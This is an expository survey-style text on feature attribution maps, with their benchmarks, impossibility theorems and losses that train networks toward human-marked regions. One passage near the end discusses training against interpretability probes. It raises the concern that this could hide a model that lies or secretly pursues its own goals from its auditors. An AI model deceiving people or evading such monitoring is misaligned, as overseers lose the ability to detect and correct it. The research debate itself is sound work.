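Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the data so that they know which feature a network needs for high accuracy. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) first reassigns the labels so that the original image content predicts them less well, and then adds a watermark that predicts the new labels. The labels are reassigned because the network could otherwise ignore the watermark and use the rest of the image. A network trained on the changed data can reach high accuracy only by using the watermark, so a map that gives the watermark no importance must be wrong.

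Other benchmarks deliberately include something irrelevant. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained pairs of networks in which a feature's relative importance was known, and found that some methods gave too much importance to features that mattered less. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background is unrelated to the shape, so the benchmark counts any importance assigned to the background as an error.

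That is a strong assumption, because a network can react to something that carries no information about the label, such as a round hat that resembles a circle, and a faithful map should show this. The only way to be sure what a map should show is to build both the network and the data by hand, as *XAI-Units* (2025) does. The two-input network f is a small example of this approach. *AttributionLab* (2023) also uses a fully synthetic setting, and acknowledges that it may look primitive beside real networks. A method that fails in such a setting has a definite fault, but success there may not carry over to real networks.

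In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) report the most troubling recent result. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The table shows how often each network gave a random dog a higher dog score than a random cat.

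| Watermark in training | Tested with it mostly on dogs | Tested with it on half of each | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| On half of each | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| None | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The first network had learned the shortcut, because it did much worse when the watermark no longer indicated a dog. Clark and colleagues then divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. They computed importance with integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (which resembles expected gradients) and deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation.

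All five methods highlighted the watermark in all three networks, including the one trained without it. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in this highlighting, while whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, and the methods assigned the watermark much less importance when the images encoded bright pixels as small numbers.

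Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is. This conclusion may be too strong for the third network, whose score fell from 89.8% to 84.7% when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs. The watermark did affect its answers, so a faithful map could highlight it. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the attributions, which might have shown a difference between the networks. But the first network relied on the watermark far more than the others did, and the size of the attributions barely reflected this. A highlighted watermark is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a shortcut.

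### The impossibility theorem

Experiments can't rule out that better settings would fix these failures. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no choice of settings is enough to answer one important kind of question, which is how the score responds when one feature of an input x moves by up to some amount δ. Examples include whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's score and whether changing the pixels of a watermark would alter a diagnosis.

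The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around x, and at least some of the baseline lies outside the range from x − δ to x + δ.
- The networks under consideration are flexible enough to have any chosen behaviour inside that range and to follow simple straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

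Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a statistical test. The user sees only the attributions and has to choose between two hypotheses, such as "the network ignores this feature near x" and "the network responds to it". Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the networks that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

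specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both measures, and always rejecting scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better combination than these guesses.

The proof depends on changing the network far from x. The table shows five single-input networks that all score 1 at x = 1. Because there is only one input and the baseline is 0, every complete method gives that input the same attribution, F(1) − F(0).

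| Network F(x) | Behaviour close to x = 1 | F(0) | Attribution at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clip(2x − 0.5, 0, 1) | flat | 0 | 1 |
| x | rises | 0 | 1 |
| min(4x, 2 − x) | falls | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | flat | 1 | 0 |
| \|2x − 1\| | rises | 1 | 0 |

The first three networks have the same attribution, but each responds differently to a small increase in x. The first and fourth behave identically near x = 1 but have different attributions. So a positive attribution doesn't mean that raising the input raises the score, and an input with zero attribution can still affect the score.

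The same construction works in general. We can choose any behaviour near x, which also fixes F(x). Since part of the baseline lies farther away, we can change the function there to make F(x) minus the average baseline score equal any number. For a network with more inputs, we can make the score depend only on the chosen feature. By linearity, that feature then gets the same attribution as in the one-input case.

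Suppose two networks have the same attribution, but the first hypothesis is true of one and the second is true of the other. The user's rule depends only on the attribution, so it rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability t in both cases. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − t and its sensitivity at most t, so the two add up to at most 1.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found attributions unreliable for simple functions and trained networks. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the local slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments.

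The experiments on images are less informative than those on tabular data. They treated each pixel as a feature, and even the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better than guessing. Most people who use an attribution map on a photograph want to know which regions the network used, which these experiments didn't measure.

### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem doesn't apply to the input gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient can be used to determine without error whether the score is sensitive to a feature. On some of the tabular datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME also did much better than guessing for changes of moderate size. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models either, because their behaviour near x determines their behaviour everywhere.

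The theorem also does not make complete attributions wrong. In all five one-input networks, the attribution correctly gives the difference in score between x and the baseline, but it is a mistake to read it as an answer about nearby inputs. If the change of interest is large enough to include the whole baseline, such as replacing the background with the baseline's background, the second assumption fails and the theorem does not apply.

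The surest method is to ask the network directly. Choose n random values for the feature within the range δ, run the network on each, and see whether the score moves. If the score can't change by more than L per unit of input, this finds a change of size ε with a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raises a false alarm. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, for example, 22 runs give a sensitivity of 90%. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the pixels. Checking every region of a photograph in this way is impractical, so a user still needs some idea of where to look.

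### Rankings across retrained networks

A second theorem concerns whether a ranking would survive retraining. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads consider features that are strongly correlated with one another, and rank them by their overall importance in a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j is more important in that model.
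- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the score.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. Under this assumption, no ranking has all three properties.

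The proof starts with two such features, j and k. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k. Because the ranking is stable, it must keep that order for every model. But k is more important than j in some model, so the ranking is not faithful for that model. The same argument works if the ranking puts k first.

For example, no single ranking describes both the object-only and the background-only version of the smooth two-input network, with weights (8,0) and (0,8).

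Correlated features don't always satisfy the assumption, since one may be so much more useful that every trained model prefers it. Caraker and colleagues argue that the assumption holds when the features are interchangeable and the training procedure treats them alike. In their survey of 77 public datasets, retraining changed the feature rankings in 68%. They recommend averaging each feature's importance over at least 25 trained models and reporting a tie where features are interchangeable.

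A faithful map should change if retraining produces a network that uses different evidence, so this theorem is less of a problem than it seems for someone who wants to explain a single network. It is a reason not to treat one network's ranking as a fact about the disease or the loan market.

### What to trust in each kind of map

Most of these methods compute a well-defined quantity. People can rely on a map for that quantity, but not as a general guide to what the network uses.

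| Method | What the map can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | How the score responds to very small changes at this input | That a feature with a zero gradient is unused |
| SmoothGrad | The average response to small changes around this input | What happens when a whole region disappears |
| Grad-CAM | Where the chosen layer has features that raise the class score, by a rough estimate | Which pixels activated those features |
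| Guided backpropagation | Very little by itself, unless a test on the same network and task supports it | That a sharp outline is what the network relies on |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | How a particular rule divides the difference in score from a stated baseline | How the score responds near the input |
| Shapley values, SHAP | The average effect of adding a feature, given a stated way to fill in missing ones | That a network ignores a feature with a value of zero |
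| LRP, AttnLRP | How the chosen rules distribute the score through this network | That a highlighted feature was a shortcut in training |
| Occlusion | The effect of one particular replacement | That a part with no effect is unused, since another part may back it up |
| LIME, RISE | A summary of the scores on the masked images that the method tried | The separate effect of each region |

When a network may have learned a shortcut, an attribution map is most useful for choosing what to test next. In the watermark experiment, the maps hardly distinguished the network that had learned the shortcut from the other two. Moving the watermark so that it no longer indicated a dog identified that network immediately.

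## Does a corrected map mean a corrected network?

Attribution supervision sometimes improves both a network's maps and its behaviour, as on Waterbirds. The better map may not have caused the better behaviour, because the added loss also changes training in other ways. For example, it can keep the network from fitting the training labels as closely, which alone may weaken its reliance on a shortcut. One test is to train with the same loss but wrong annotations. If these help just as much, the gain didn't come from the human knowledge in the correct annotations.

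The best-known experiment of this kind used networks that answer questions about photographs.

### HINT and SCR

In visual question answering (VQA), a network receives a photograph and a question and picks an answer from a fixed list. About 40% of questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so a network can take a shortcut and do fairly well on them without using the picture. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this shortcut by rearranging the questions so that the common answers in training differ from those in the test.

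The experiments mostly used a network called UpDn. An object detector finds the main objects in the photograph and describes each with a list of numbers. UpDn then combines these lists with the question. An attribution map for UpDn therefore has one number per object.

HINT, the method that Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Taking a HINT*, compares two rankings of these objects. The human ranking comes from the maps that Das and colleagues collected by having people sharpen blurred photographs. If E_in is the average human importance inside an object's box and E_out the average outside it, the object's human importance is E_in/(E_in + E_out). The network's importance α for an object is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the object's numbers, added up. The loss is

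total loss = Σ |α_b − α_a| + λ · label loss

where the sum covers every pair of objects that people rank a above b and the network ranks b above a. Rankings are easier to compare than sizes, because human importance lies between 0 and 1 and a gradient can be any size.

With human maps for about 6% of the data, accuracy on the VQA-CP test rose from 39.5% to 46.7%. The rank correlation between the network's importance values and people's rose from −0.09 to 0.18. Applying the same ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights left accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that later layers can ignore an object however much attention it gets. When they hid objects one at a time, the effect on the score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and 0.10 with the attention weights.

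HINT looks only at the correct answer. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, show a network that focuses on a banana but says the man is eating a hot dog, a much more common answer in training. Their method, SCR, starts from a list of six objects that are probably relevant and adds two terms to the label loss:

- The influence term grows if objects off the list affect the correct answer more than the most influential listed object, v*, does.
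- The self-critical term takes up to five wrong answers that the network prefers to the correct one. It adds Σ w(a)·(S(a, v*) − S(correct, v*)), where S is an answer's sensitivity to an object and w(a) is small if the wrong answer means nearly the same as the right one.

SCR reached 49.2% with the sharpened maps, 49.5% with lists taken from people's written explanations, and 48.5% with lists of objects mentioned in the question or answer. The question-and-answer lists contained only a little over half of the objects on the human lists, which was an early hint that the human evidence might not be contributing much to the result.

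### The same losses with random cues

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained both methods with human cues and with three kinds of wrong cues. Inverted cues replace each importance s with 1 − s, which rewards the network for relying on whatever people ignored. The other two kinds are random numbers between 0 and 1, either fixed or redrawn for each pass through the data. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. In VQA v2, the original dataset, answers that are common in training are also common in the test.

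| Training | VQA-CP, training questions | VQA-CP, test | VQA v2, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, inverted cues | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| HINT, changing random cues | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, inverted cues | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
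| SCR, fixed random cues | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| SCR, changing random cues | 69.6% | 49.2% | 61.5% |
| No cues, penalty on 1% of the data | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

On the VQA-CP test, wrong cues worked as well as human ones, with no statistically significant difference between the versions of either method. The versions also tended to succeed on the same questions. HINT with human cues and HINT with fixed random cues were both right or both wrong 90.9% of the time.

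The maps were somewhat better with human cues than with wrong ones. The most influential object for a correct answer was more often among the three that people considered most relevant, though this was true of only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's. The human cues made no difference to test accuracy.

Shrestha and colleagues suspected a regularisation effect, meaning that the losses helped by preventing the network from fitting the training answers so closely. A network that has partly forgotten which answers are common in training will do better on a test where other answers are common. To check this, they designed a penalty that uses neither cues nor a map. It trains the network to give every answer a score of zero, whether the answer is right or wrong:

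total loss = CE(p, correct answers) + CE(p, all zeros)

CE is the cross-entropy, and p holds a separate probability for each possible answer. If an answer's target is t, the sum of the two terms is lowest at p = t/2. The penalty therefore halves every target and provides no information about the picture. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%, more than HINT achieved.

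They also cite the fall in training accuracy, arguing that a network that truly used the picture would do well on both sets of questions. This is weaker evidence, because memorised answers raise accuracy on the training questions, and a network that stopped relying on them could lose accuracy there even if it used the picture well. The result with random cues is much stronger evidence, because those cues contain no information about what is relevant but still reproduce the entire gain.

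The result doesn't show that every attribution loss works this way. Memorised answers score so poorly on VQA-CP that many ways of disrupting them will raise accuracy. On VQA v2, every version lowered accuracy.

### Tests in which the cues did matter

Random cues have since become a control for newer methods. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) adds four terms to the label loss. Two act on the map by penalising importance on irrelevant objects and rewarding similarity to human importance. The other two act on behaviour by training the network to answer correctly when only the relevant objects are visible and to be unsure when only the irrelevant ones are. The table shows accuracy on three datasets whose common answers change between training and test.

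| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Labels, with random objects hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random cues | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

HINT and SCR did not significantly outperform the better of the two methods without cues. VisFIS did, but when given random cues it performed worse than training on labels alone, so its gains depended on the human information.

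It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the map. On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes, rewarding similarity to human importance by itself raised accuracy from 36.8% to 41.6%, and training on the relevant objects alone raised it to 40.9%. The full method had the highest accuracy, but its maps were less human-like than those of the network trained only on labels. Their rank correlation with human importance was 0.23, compared with 0.29 for the label-only network.

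Ying and colleagues think the missing factor is faithfulness. They sorted about 4 million predictions by how well each map did on deletion tests. Among the most faithful maps, the network was right about 90% of the time when the map most closely matched human judgments of importance, and about 12.5% of the time when it matched them least. Among the least faithful maps, agreement with human judgments had essentially no relation to accuracy. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, but it fits the idea that correcting a map helps only if the map describes the network.

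The results may also have been weak because the cues often pointed to something the network couldn't use. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the detector had correctly described all the relevant objects for only 30% of their GQA training questions. If the detector describes a cow as something else, a loss that raises the importance of that object trains the network to rely on a wrong description.

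The missing descriptions were added to the training data, and the models were tested on questions whose relevant objects the detector had found. On the test with changed answers, accuracy was 62.5% without an attribution loss, 64.2% with HINT, 64.3% with SCR and 68.8% with VisFIS. In the usual set-up, HINT and SCR had done slightly worse than training without an attribution loss. Making the cues more precise, by checking an object's description as well as its position, raised accuracy by 2.4 points with VisFIS, 2.2 with a loss on attention weights, and less than one with HINT and SCR.

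The repair did not consistently help on VQA-HAT, where the questions need more common sense and fewer objects have labels. In a second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that shortcuts remain widespread even in tests with changed answers. If so, higher accuracy on such a test doesn't show that a network has started to use the picture.

### X-rays from different hospitals and angles

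Medical scans allow a more direct comparison of maps and behaviour, because researchers can choose which patients to include and so control the shortcut. One of the losses tested on them is GradMask, from Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*. It penalises the input gradient outside the marked region:

total loss = label loss + λ · ‖(1 − M) · ∂|s₁ − s₀|/∂x‖

M is the mask, and s₁ and s₀ are the network's outputs for "diseased" and "healthy". Using their difference lets the network respond to anything that raises both outputs equally, since an equal rise doesn't affect the diagnosis.

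The first tests used only 64 or 128 training scans. They measured AUC, the probability that a network gives a random diseased scan a higher score than a random healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5. GradMask raised AUC from 0.809 to 0.836 for liver scans and slightly for pancreas and heart scans, but lowered it from 0.826 to 0.798 for brain tumours. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Ying and colleagues also found no significant gain from GradMask on their question-answering datasets.

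Viviano and colleagues then built two X-ray tasks with stronger shortcuts:

- **Site.** The network had to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the diseased patients came from one of two image collections, and in the test most came from the other. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the two collections visibly differ.
- **View.** The network had to detect pneumonia. In training, 90% of the diseased patients had X-rays taken from one direction, front to back or back to front, and in the test this was reversed. The masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

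They trained ten networks with each method and computed the IoU between the masks and three kinds of map. Each table cell lists the IoU for the input gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion, in that order. The ActDiff loss matches a network's internal values on original and shuffled backgrounds.

| Training | Site: AUC | Site: IoU | View: AUC | View: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.08 |
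| Shuffled backgrounds only | 0.77 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07, 0.08, 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62, 0.58, 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08, 0.02, 0.04 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.08 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38, 0.33, 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11, 0.05, 0.08 |

In the site task, GradMask and ActDiff improved both the maps and the predictions. But the gains in AUC were small, given that networks trained on labels alone varied by about 0.05 between runs. Training on shuffled backgrounds produced the best predictions, yet it hardly changed the maps' overlap with the mask.

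The two outcomes differ much more clearly in the view task. The ordinary network was usually wrong, with an AUC of 0.20, because it followed the shortcut. ActDiff raised AUC to 0.68, but overlap with the boxes fell by all three measures, from 0.05 to 0.02 with integrated gradients. GradMask had the highest overlap by the input gradient, but its predictions were no better than guessing.

A likely reason is that the direction of an X-ray changes the appearance of the whole chest, so the shortcut is inside the boxes as well as outside them. A map can't show which property of a region the network uses. Viviano and colleagues likewise suggest that, in the networks trained on masked images, filters learned inside the mask may respond to similar patterns outside it.

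They did find that AUC and IoU rose together on their artificial images of crosses, where the shortcut was a separate box in a corner. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from their X-ray results, which come from small medical datasets with very large differences between training and test. When the patients were evenly mixed, so that there was no shortcut to remove, ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 in the site task and from 0.76 to 0.60 in the view task, while GradMask left both almost unchanged.

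### A newer loss and controls with the same masks

Masks can help a network even if nobody uses them to correct a map, so a fair test of an attribution loss has to give its competitors the same masks. *Where Not to Learn*, from February 2026, includes such a test. In this paper, Chen and colleagues train on the ranking from subset-selection attribution, where G(S) is high if the regions in S preserve the network's answer when kept and weaken it when removed. There are two penalties:

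- The deviation loss applies if the top-ranked region lies mostly outside the mask. It equals G for that region alone.
- The redundancy loss applies to each later region outside the mask. It equals the amount by which adding the region raised G, or zero if G didn't rise.

The penalties apply only to background regions outside the mask that contribute to the network's output, and only for training images that the network already classifies correctly with a probability above 0.75.

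In the two-input network f, either input alone gives G = 1 and both together give G = 2. If the search picks the background first, the deviation loss is 1. If it picks the object first, the background then adds 1 to G, and the redundancy loss is 1. For the object-only network, both losses are zero. So at (1,1), this method detects the shortcut, while the input gradient and occlusion both miss it.

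The example also shows why the method is hard to classify. Training can lower G for the background only by making the network less confident when it gets the background alone, or more confident when the background is missing. The method uses an attribution map to choose the regions, but it penalizes the network's outputs on altered images.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with two controls that used the same masks but no attribution loss. One randomly removed backgrounds during training, and the other pasted objects onto backgrounds from other images. The table gives average accuracy on ordinary test images over three runs.

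| Dataset and network | Labels only | Backgrounds removed | Backgrounds swapped | Attribution loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.61% | 64.35% | 64.78% | 65.43% |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.82% | 57.45% | 58.76% | 58.06% |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.16% | 56.29% | 55.91% | 55.90% |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.05% | 80.05% | 80.62% | 79.84% |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.05% | 76.94% | 74.89% | 79.44% |
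| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.30% | 70.76% | 69.13% | 73.14% |

The attribution loss beat training on labels alone in all six comparisons and beat both controls in three. Its average gain over labels alone was 4.5 points. Using the masks to remove backgrounds gained 3.5, so most of the average gain did not require the attribution loss. The loss had a clearer advantage on ImageNet-S with ViT and ResNet-101, where it scored more than two points above the better control. It also made each pass through the data take 1.8 to 10.9 times as long.

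To check that the maps had improved on more than one measure, the researchers ran the pointing game on Saliency-Bench with attribution methods they had not used in training.

| Network | RISE, labels only | RISE, attribution loss | Gradient-based map, labels only | Gradient-based map, attribution loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24.0% | 25.3% | 33.5% | 32.9% |
| ViT | 38.0% | 42.0% | 34.0% | 35.6% |
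| ResNet-101 | 40.3% | 46.0% | 37.9% | 48.9% |

Five of the six scores rose. The change for ResNet-101 is large, but the changes for CLIP are small enough to be due to chance. Better maps sometimes came with worse predictions. On ImageNet-S with ViT, XIL and MEGL, two older losses on gradient-based maps, raised the pointing score from 87% to 91% but lowered accuracy from 79% to about 70%.

None of these tests used images in which a known shortcut misleads the network, so they can't show that the loss stopped the network from using one. In the closest test, a single run with noise added to the images, the corrected ResNet-101 was 45.7% accurate and the ordinary one 12.2%. The corrected CLIP was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, but it lost more of its original accuracy.

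Chen and colleagues also tried the method on AgentCPM-GUI, a multimodal language model that operates a phone. The model receives a screenshot and a request, writes out its reasoning and chooses where to tap. The researchers collected 936 Android tasks that each need one tap, with a box drawn around the right button. The attribution covers the whole written output, including the reasoning.

| Training | Successful taps | Average distance from the button | Pointing game |
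|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 84.61% | 94.71 | 81.53% |
| Examples, with areas outside the box hidden or blurred | 86.15% | 85.26 | 84.62% |
| Reinforcement learning, with a reward for accurate taps | 87.69% | 78.42 | 76.92% |
| Examples and attribution loss | 89.23% | 78.64 | 86.15% |

Each row comes from a single training run. The percentages fit a test set of 65 tasks, with 55, 56, 57 and 58 successful taps, so the best and worst methods probably differ by three taps, which is too few to rank them. The reinforcement learning result is still interesting because the agent tapped more accurately than after training on examples alone, but its maps pointed to the right button less often.

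### Using a map as a check after training on it

Once a network has been trained to produce good maps, a good map is weaker evidence that the network uses the right features. A network's maps can be altered without changing its accuracy, so good maps and high accuracy together don't prove that it uses the right features.

Corrected maps can mislead people in the same way. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied HINT to a network that writes captions, and showed people maps from the original and corrected networks for the same caption. People were judging the maps, which the loss had optimised, and they found the corrected network more reasonable in 49.9% of comparisons and preferred the original in 33.1%. Yet the standard measure of caption quality hardly changed, rising from 0.90 to 0.92 on one version of the dataset and falling from 1.06 to 1.04 on the other.

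A second attribution method gives a better check if it works differently from the one in the loss. In the X-ray view task, GradMask raised IoU for the input gradient, which it penalises directly, from 0.10 to 0.17, but IoU for occlusion stayed at 0.08. Someone who checked only the gradient would have thought that the correction had worked. RISE is a less independent check on subset selection than a gradient map is, because RISE and subset selection both score partly hidden images.

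AI safety researchers have a similar dispute about training on other signals from inside a model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trains small classifiers called probes to detect false statements from a language model's internal activations. It then uses the probes' scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is much cheaper than checking each fact. Goodfire argues more broadly that developers now train a model first and find out afterwards what it has learned, and that its tools could guide the training instead.

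The main objection to training on model internals is that interpretability tools should be held out for evaluation, like a test set. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay in favour of such research, calls this the strongest concern. Developers may need these tools to find out whether a model is lying or secretly pursuing its own goals, and training against the tools might stop them from working without fixing the model. One reply is that ordinary training already optimises an imperfect measure, the model's visible behaviour, and people accept that. Another essay defends interpretability-in-the-loop training, though its title calls the defence "highly contingent", and the debate was still going on in July 2026. A possible compromise is to train on some methods and keep the most reliable ones for auditing.

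Losing a check matters less for shortcuts than for hidden goals, because researchers can often build a test in which the shortcut fails. Ying and colleagues looked for a substitute for such a test that would need only ordinary test data. Across many networks trained on CLEVR-XAI, ordinary test accuracy correlated at 0.863 with accuracy on data where the common answers had changed. Adding measures of whether the network relied on the relevant objects gave 0.852, and adding the plausibility and faithfulness of its maps gave 0.861. Neither addition improved the prediction, so Ying and colleagues still recommend testing on the changed data.

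## Are human-marked regions the right target?

Training towards an annotation mask assumes that the marked region holds the evidence a network should use. Supporters argue that people know things the training data can't teach. A radiologist, for example, knows that lesions look much the same in every hospital but metal tokens vary.

A network that uses the same evidence as people is also easier to check. If it bases a diagnosis on the lesion, a doctor can look at the lesion and disagree. If it relies on faint patterns across the whole scan, it may be right more often, but the doctor can't tell when it is about to fail.

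### Training towards human clicks

Linsley and colleagues (2019) tried this with ordinary photographs in *Learning What and Where to Attend*. They collected nearly half a million human maps with an online game called ClickMe. The player picks out the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object, and those parts appear on a blank canvas for a neural network that tries to name the object. The researchers then used the maps to train a network's attention module, which strengthens or weakens features at each place in the image. This raised accuracy on ImageNet and made the network's features more like the ones people use.

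*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared human click maps with the input gradients of 84 networks. Each network's score is its rank correlation with the human maps divided by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. A score of 100% means that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

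DenseNet121 had the highest score, at only 38%, and more accurate networks tended to score lower. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, about the same as a network with 63% accuracy. About half the networks did no better than the average click map, which is the same for every photograph and mostly highlights the centre.

To raise the scores, Fel and colleagues added a loss they call the neural harmonizer:

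total loss = label loss + λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(A))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(H))⁺‖ + λ₂ · Σ θ²

A is the input gradient, H is the click map, and θ is the set of weights. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several sizes, so two maps that narrowly miss each other can still partly match at the coarser sizes. The function z rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because gradients and click frequencies have different units, and the plus sign sets negative values to 0. With this loss, a vision transformer's score rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%.

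The rise in similarity is unsurprising, since the loss and the score use the same kind of map. The rise in accuracy is more interesting but could have other causes. Fel and colleagues checked that their training recipe gives VGG16 and ResNet50 the usual accuracy without the harmonizer, but don't mention this check for the transformer. They also didn't compare the click maps with random ones, the control that overturned the case for HINT and SCR.

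The best evidence in "Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans" is a behavioural experiment. In it, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a photograph contained an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its important pixels visible. As more pixels appeared, the harmonized transformer's accuracy improved much as people's did, although it had never trained on this task. However, the visible pixels were chosen using a clicking game similar to the one that supplied the transformer's training data, so networks that rely on the parts people click have an advantage on this test.

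*Adversarial alignment* (2023) reports results for six harmonized versions of a small ConvNeXt. Increasing the weight of the human maps tenfold left similarity between 71% and 75% and accuracy between 75.4% and 75.9%. MaxViT, another network, reached 78.6% accuracy but only 45.3% similarity, so a network's design seems to matter more than the weight of the human maps.

Networks can also become more human-like without human maps. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), a ResNet50 with adversarial training matched the click maps most closely, capturing about half of their variation. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found the best match in networks that learned both to label images and to model the images themselves.

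It is unclear why accurate networks differ from people. Fel and colleagues think the networks may be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet, in which case the click maps are a good correction. The 2025 paper suggests that larger networks have found visual strategies that biological vision has trouble using. If those strategies also work on new data, training towards clicks discards useful strategies.

### When context is good evidence

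An animal's surroundings are evidence of its species, and training a network with a mask around the animal teaches it to ignore that evidence. Suppose a network classifies photographs of two species. It can recognise the animal itself in 70% of them and guesses in the rest, so its accuracy is 85%. In the places where the training photographs were taken, the habitat matches the species 90% of the time, whether or not the animal is clear. If the network uses the habitat when the animal is unclear, its accuracy is 70% + 0.9 × 30% = 97%.

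In a region where the habitat matches only 20% of the time, the second network drops to 76%, while the first still gets 85%. The mask therefore lowers accuracy by 12 points in the first region and raises it by 9 in the second. Whether the mask is a good target depends on where people will use the network, which the annotator may not know.

*From Attribution to Action* proves that, on data like the training data, the best possible predictor that uses only some of the relevant features can't have a lower expected squared error than the best one that uses them all. The restricted predictor's error is strictly higher if the missing features would have improved its prediction.

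Some medical results suggest that training a model to match human markings may reduce its accuracy. In *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to match its attention maps to radiologists' markings of four findings. The F1 score fell from 68.2% to 66.9%, while AUC rose from 88.1% to 88.4%. A loss that uses no markings and only pushes the maps for different findings apart reached an AUC of 89.3%. Adding the markings left AUC unchanged but raised F1 from 67.6% to 69.4%. Shu and colleagues conclude that strong agreement with people can reduce accuracy. Their evidence for this is weak, because the fall in F1 is no larger than the variation between their runs, but they also have no evidence that markings alone help.

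### Careless borders and missing regions

Even when annotators have the right evidence in mind, they may mark it poorly. *RES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes three problems. People draw borders inaccurately. They stop once they have marked enough to justify the answer, so they may leave one flower unmarked in a photograph of several wildflowers. And they mark each pixel as either relevant or not, while the values in an attribution map vary continuously.

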